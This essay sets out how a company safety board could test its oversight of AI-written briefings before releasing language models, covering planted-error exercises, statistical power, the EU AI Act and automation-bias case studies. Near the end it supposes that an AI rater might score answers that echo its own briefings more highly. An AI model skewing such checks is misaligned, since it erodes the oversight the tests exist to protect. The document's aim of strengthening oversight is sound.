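If the board finds 60% of planted errors, the chance that it misses at least one of four in a year is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 87%. Safety would then depend entirely on the tester revealing each error before the vote. A screener can look at the bag again without the false gun, but a board member who has spent an evening reasoning from a false withdrawal time may still be influenced by it, even if the tester corrects it promptly. The member may also have repeated the figure to a colleague who never hears the correction.

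Phishing drills show how people react to tests like this. In a drill, an organisation sends its staff imitations of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and people who click the link usually land on a training page. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a plan for such a drill. Participants found the drill more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if those who clicked would face an interview or lose their jobs. The study did not measure reactions to a real drill.

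When board members are appointed, they could agree that exercises may contain false statements. This wouldn't spoil the surprise, because they wouldn't know which statements were false. But their consent isn't enough for a live decision, because a bad release would also harm customers and strangers, who haven't consented.

The content of a test can also upset people. According to ITPro's *'They risk damaging confidence'*, the interim chief executive of a Canadian health board apologised after a phishing drill offered staff paid leave. Schwab and colleagues describe a similar case at Tribune Publishing, where fake emails promised bonuses of 5,000 to 10,000 dollars after years of layoffs and pay cuts. A false report that a customer had died could upset a board just as badly.

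Live tests could also make members ignore sound advice. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning by Volkamer and others that employees may mistake real phishing emails for drills. If an AI briefing contains one real error on average and the tester adds another, about half of the errors members find will be planted, assuming both kinds are equally easy to find. A member who reads a correct report that the model has scored above the limit might then assume that it is a planted error.

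Planted errors should be used only in exercises, at least for a body that makes a few large decisions a year. An evaluator from outside the board should hold the answer key, with a deputy in case the evaluator is away. Neither the chair nor the AI should see it. If the key is in a folder that the AI can search, a member could uncover every planted error by asking about one odd figure. At the end of the exercise, the evaluator should go through all the errors with the members, including those everyone missed, and collect every copy of the briefing.

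### A year of testing

Suppose the safety board is about to start using AI briefings in February. A programme for its first year could look like this:

| When | What each member does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the AI arrives | Takes an unaided test on past cases | 1 |
| At each of the four real decisions | Records a first judgement (15 minutes) and defends a decision unaided (30 minutes) | 3 |
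| May | Judges ten vignettes, five with AI briefings and five with staff briefings | 3 |
| September | Marks errors in one AI briefing and one staff briefing, then agrees on a joint list with the board | 2 |
| After each of the two exercises | Goes through the answers with the evaluator (30 minutes) | 1 |
| December | Takes another unaided test, with new cases | 1 |
| Total | | 11 |

The board members would spend a combined 77 hours on this. Two raters, each spending half an hour on each of the 28 interviews, would need another 28 hours between them. Writing good cases would probably take longer than either.

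The May exercise produces 70 judgements. If answers by the same member correlate at 0.2, these are worth

$$\frac{70}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2} = \frac{70}{2.8} = 25$$

independent ones. If members get 49 of the 70 right, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 50% to 84%. The evaluator could say that the board usually decides these cases correctly, but not much more.

Comparing each member's own results with AI and staff briefings makes better use of the same 70 judgements. Each kind of briefing gets 35 judgements, and the largest possible variance of a right-or-wrong answer is 0.25, so the standard error of the difference is at most about

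$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1 - 0.2)}{35}} \approx 0.107$$

For an 80% chance of detecting it, a difference has to be 2.8 times as large, or about 30 percentage points. If three members had only AI briefings and the other four only staff briefings, it would have to be about 57 points. (Every case should go to some members with an AI briefing and to others with a staff briefing.)

The most interesting judgements are those where the briefing recommends the bad option. If this happens in two of each member's five AI vignettes and two of the five staff ones, there are 14 judgements of each kind, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 47 points. The exercise could detect a board that copies the AI's recommendations while reading staff briefings critically, but it would probably miss a more moderate problem.

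Pooling results from ten similar boards across several companies lowers the smallest detectable difference from 47 points to 15, or to about 17 if the AI's true effect varies between boards with a standard deviation of 10 points. Pooling would also show whether the safety board is unusual, which testing inside one company cannot do.

The January and December tests are harder to interpret. If the changes in members' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average fall of more than about 9 points would be too large to attribute to chance. But without a comparison group, such as companies still waiting to adopt AI, a harder December test or a bad week might explain the fall.

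For each of the year's real decisions, the evaluator should report which premises members missed in the interviews and whether the board fixed the problem before the vote.

### Refusal, secrecy and gaming

None of these measures work if the board refuses to take part. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that armed forces may be unusually well placed to govern AI, because they can control how their people use it through testing, policies and training. Few people have such control over a board. The best time to secure members' participation is probably when they join, since whoever appoints them can make testing a condition of the post. The chair should take the same tests as everyone else.

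If only some members refuse to be interviewed, the evaluator shouldn't count them as passes or leave them out without saying so. Suppose five of seven members agree to an interview and four of them meet the minimum standard. The two who refused might or might not meet it, so the true number is between four and six out of seven, and the report should give that range.

Members have good reason to fear that a rival will use their scores against them. A member who gets seven of ten vignettes right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the score is too uncertain to justify removing anyone. A Harvard Business Review article summarised in Temple University's *Phishing tests don't need to be evil* (2021) recommends testing teams instead of individuals, avoiding embarrassment and rewarding people. On the safety board, each member could see their own score while everyone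 else sees only the board's score.

A good score for the board as a whole can hide a member who understands very little. The evaluator can privately tell that member which premises to review before the vote. To use individual scores in reappointments, the company would need far more cases than this programme provides, and members would be more tempted to cheat.

Secrecy limits who can run the tests. A release file may describe security flaws that would help an attacker, so the company won't want to show it to an outsider. An internal evaluator can run the tests on real decisions if they report to someone other than the chief executive, who may want the release to go ahead. The exercises can use invented companies and contain no secrets. Companies can pool their results by reporting only how many answers were right with each kind of briefing, without sharing files or names.

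Members will also learn the vignettes if they see them repeatedly. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its planted images every year, from a library of about 1,000. A board with only ten vignettes should replace nearly all of them each year. If the evaluator keeps two old vignettes and members improve only on those, they have learned little beyond those two vignettes.

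Finally, with 28 transcripts to score, the raters may use AI themselves. An AI might give high marks to answers that sound like its own briefings, and the test would reward the copying it is supposed to detect. The specialists should write the answer key without AI. If the company does use an AI rater, the evaluator can add a few invented answers that only paraphrase the briefing, which should score 0. People who don't know the AI's marks should also score a random quarter of the real answers. If the AI gives higher marks than they do to members with AI briefings, but not to members with staff briefings, the company shouldn't use the AI's scores.

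### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring some of this for certain systems. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

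Awareness is much less than understanding. A member could remember an entire lecture on automation bias and still not know which premise a release depends on. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to put up a notice. They argue that the law should require measures that work, and suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard". They doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system.

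Article 14 probably doesn't apply to AI advice to the safety board. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, a safety component of one, or used in certain sensitive areas. Laux and Ruschemeier's examples of these areas include education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. A briefing on whether to release a language model doesn't obviously belong to any of them, however much harm the release could do. An AI that advises a panel on asylum claims is much more likely to be covered. Even in the sensitive areas, a provider can exempt its system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system even when its maker intended it only to support them.

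The duties don't apply yet, either. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the compliance date for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Those built into products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Once the rules apply, a regulator will face the same shortage of cases as an evaluator. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and that the right answer is often unknown. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions in which people worked, such as what they were told about the bias and how long they took to decide. A company that had kept first judgements and interview transcripts could give these experts much better evidence. Those records might also be used against the company, so its lawyers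 may prefer not to keep them.

### What organisations can change

A poor result may not be the members' fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that human oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them and how well the available interventions work. Only the second depends on the members' ability. A board may understand why it should withdraw a model but have no working way to do it.

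Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, show how organisations can make overreliance more or less likely. Their main comparison is between two American air defence systems with similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS.

The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of the three incidents, the system was not fully automatic, and a person confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified. That person was like a board member who approves a release because the briefing recommends it.

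If a board's default is to go ahead with a release unless somebody objects, a member who hasn't understood the briefing approves the release by saying nothing. The board could instead require each member to vote on the release and name the premise that matters most to them. The facts in its exercises should also change halfway through, so that members can't rely on a memorised routine.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and possibly requalification when the technology changes. Their examples show why announcing a change may not be enough. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After a 2023 recall, Tesla added more warnings to its driver-assistance software, but drivers received no training and could skip the summary of changes. When a developer replaces the safety board's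 AI, each member could spend about an hour working through three vignettes on which the old and new versions give different advice, before using the new version for a real decision.

They also recommend keeping designs consistent and reviewing policies regularly as systems change. A board could keep the same layout for every briefing and decide once a year which tasks the AI should do.

These are case studies of accidents, so they can't show how many accidents any of the remedies would prevent. The Army and the Navy also differ in much more than their rules for automation. The Navy's approach, which favours human decisions, also had a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.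 A board that learns only to doubt its AI could make the same kind of mistake, so its exercises should include cases in which the AI gives an unwelcome warning and is right.
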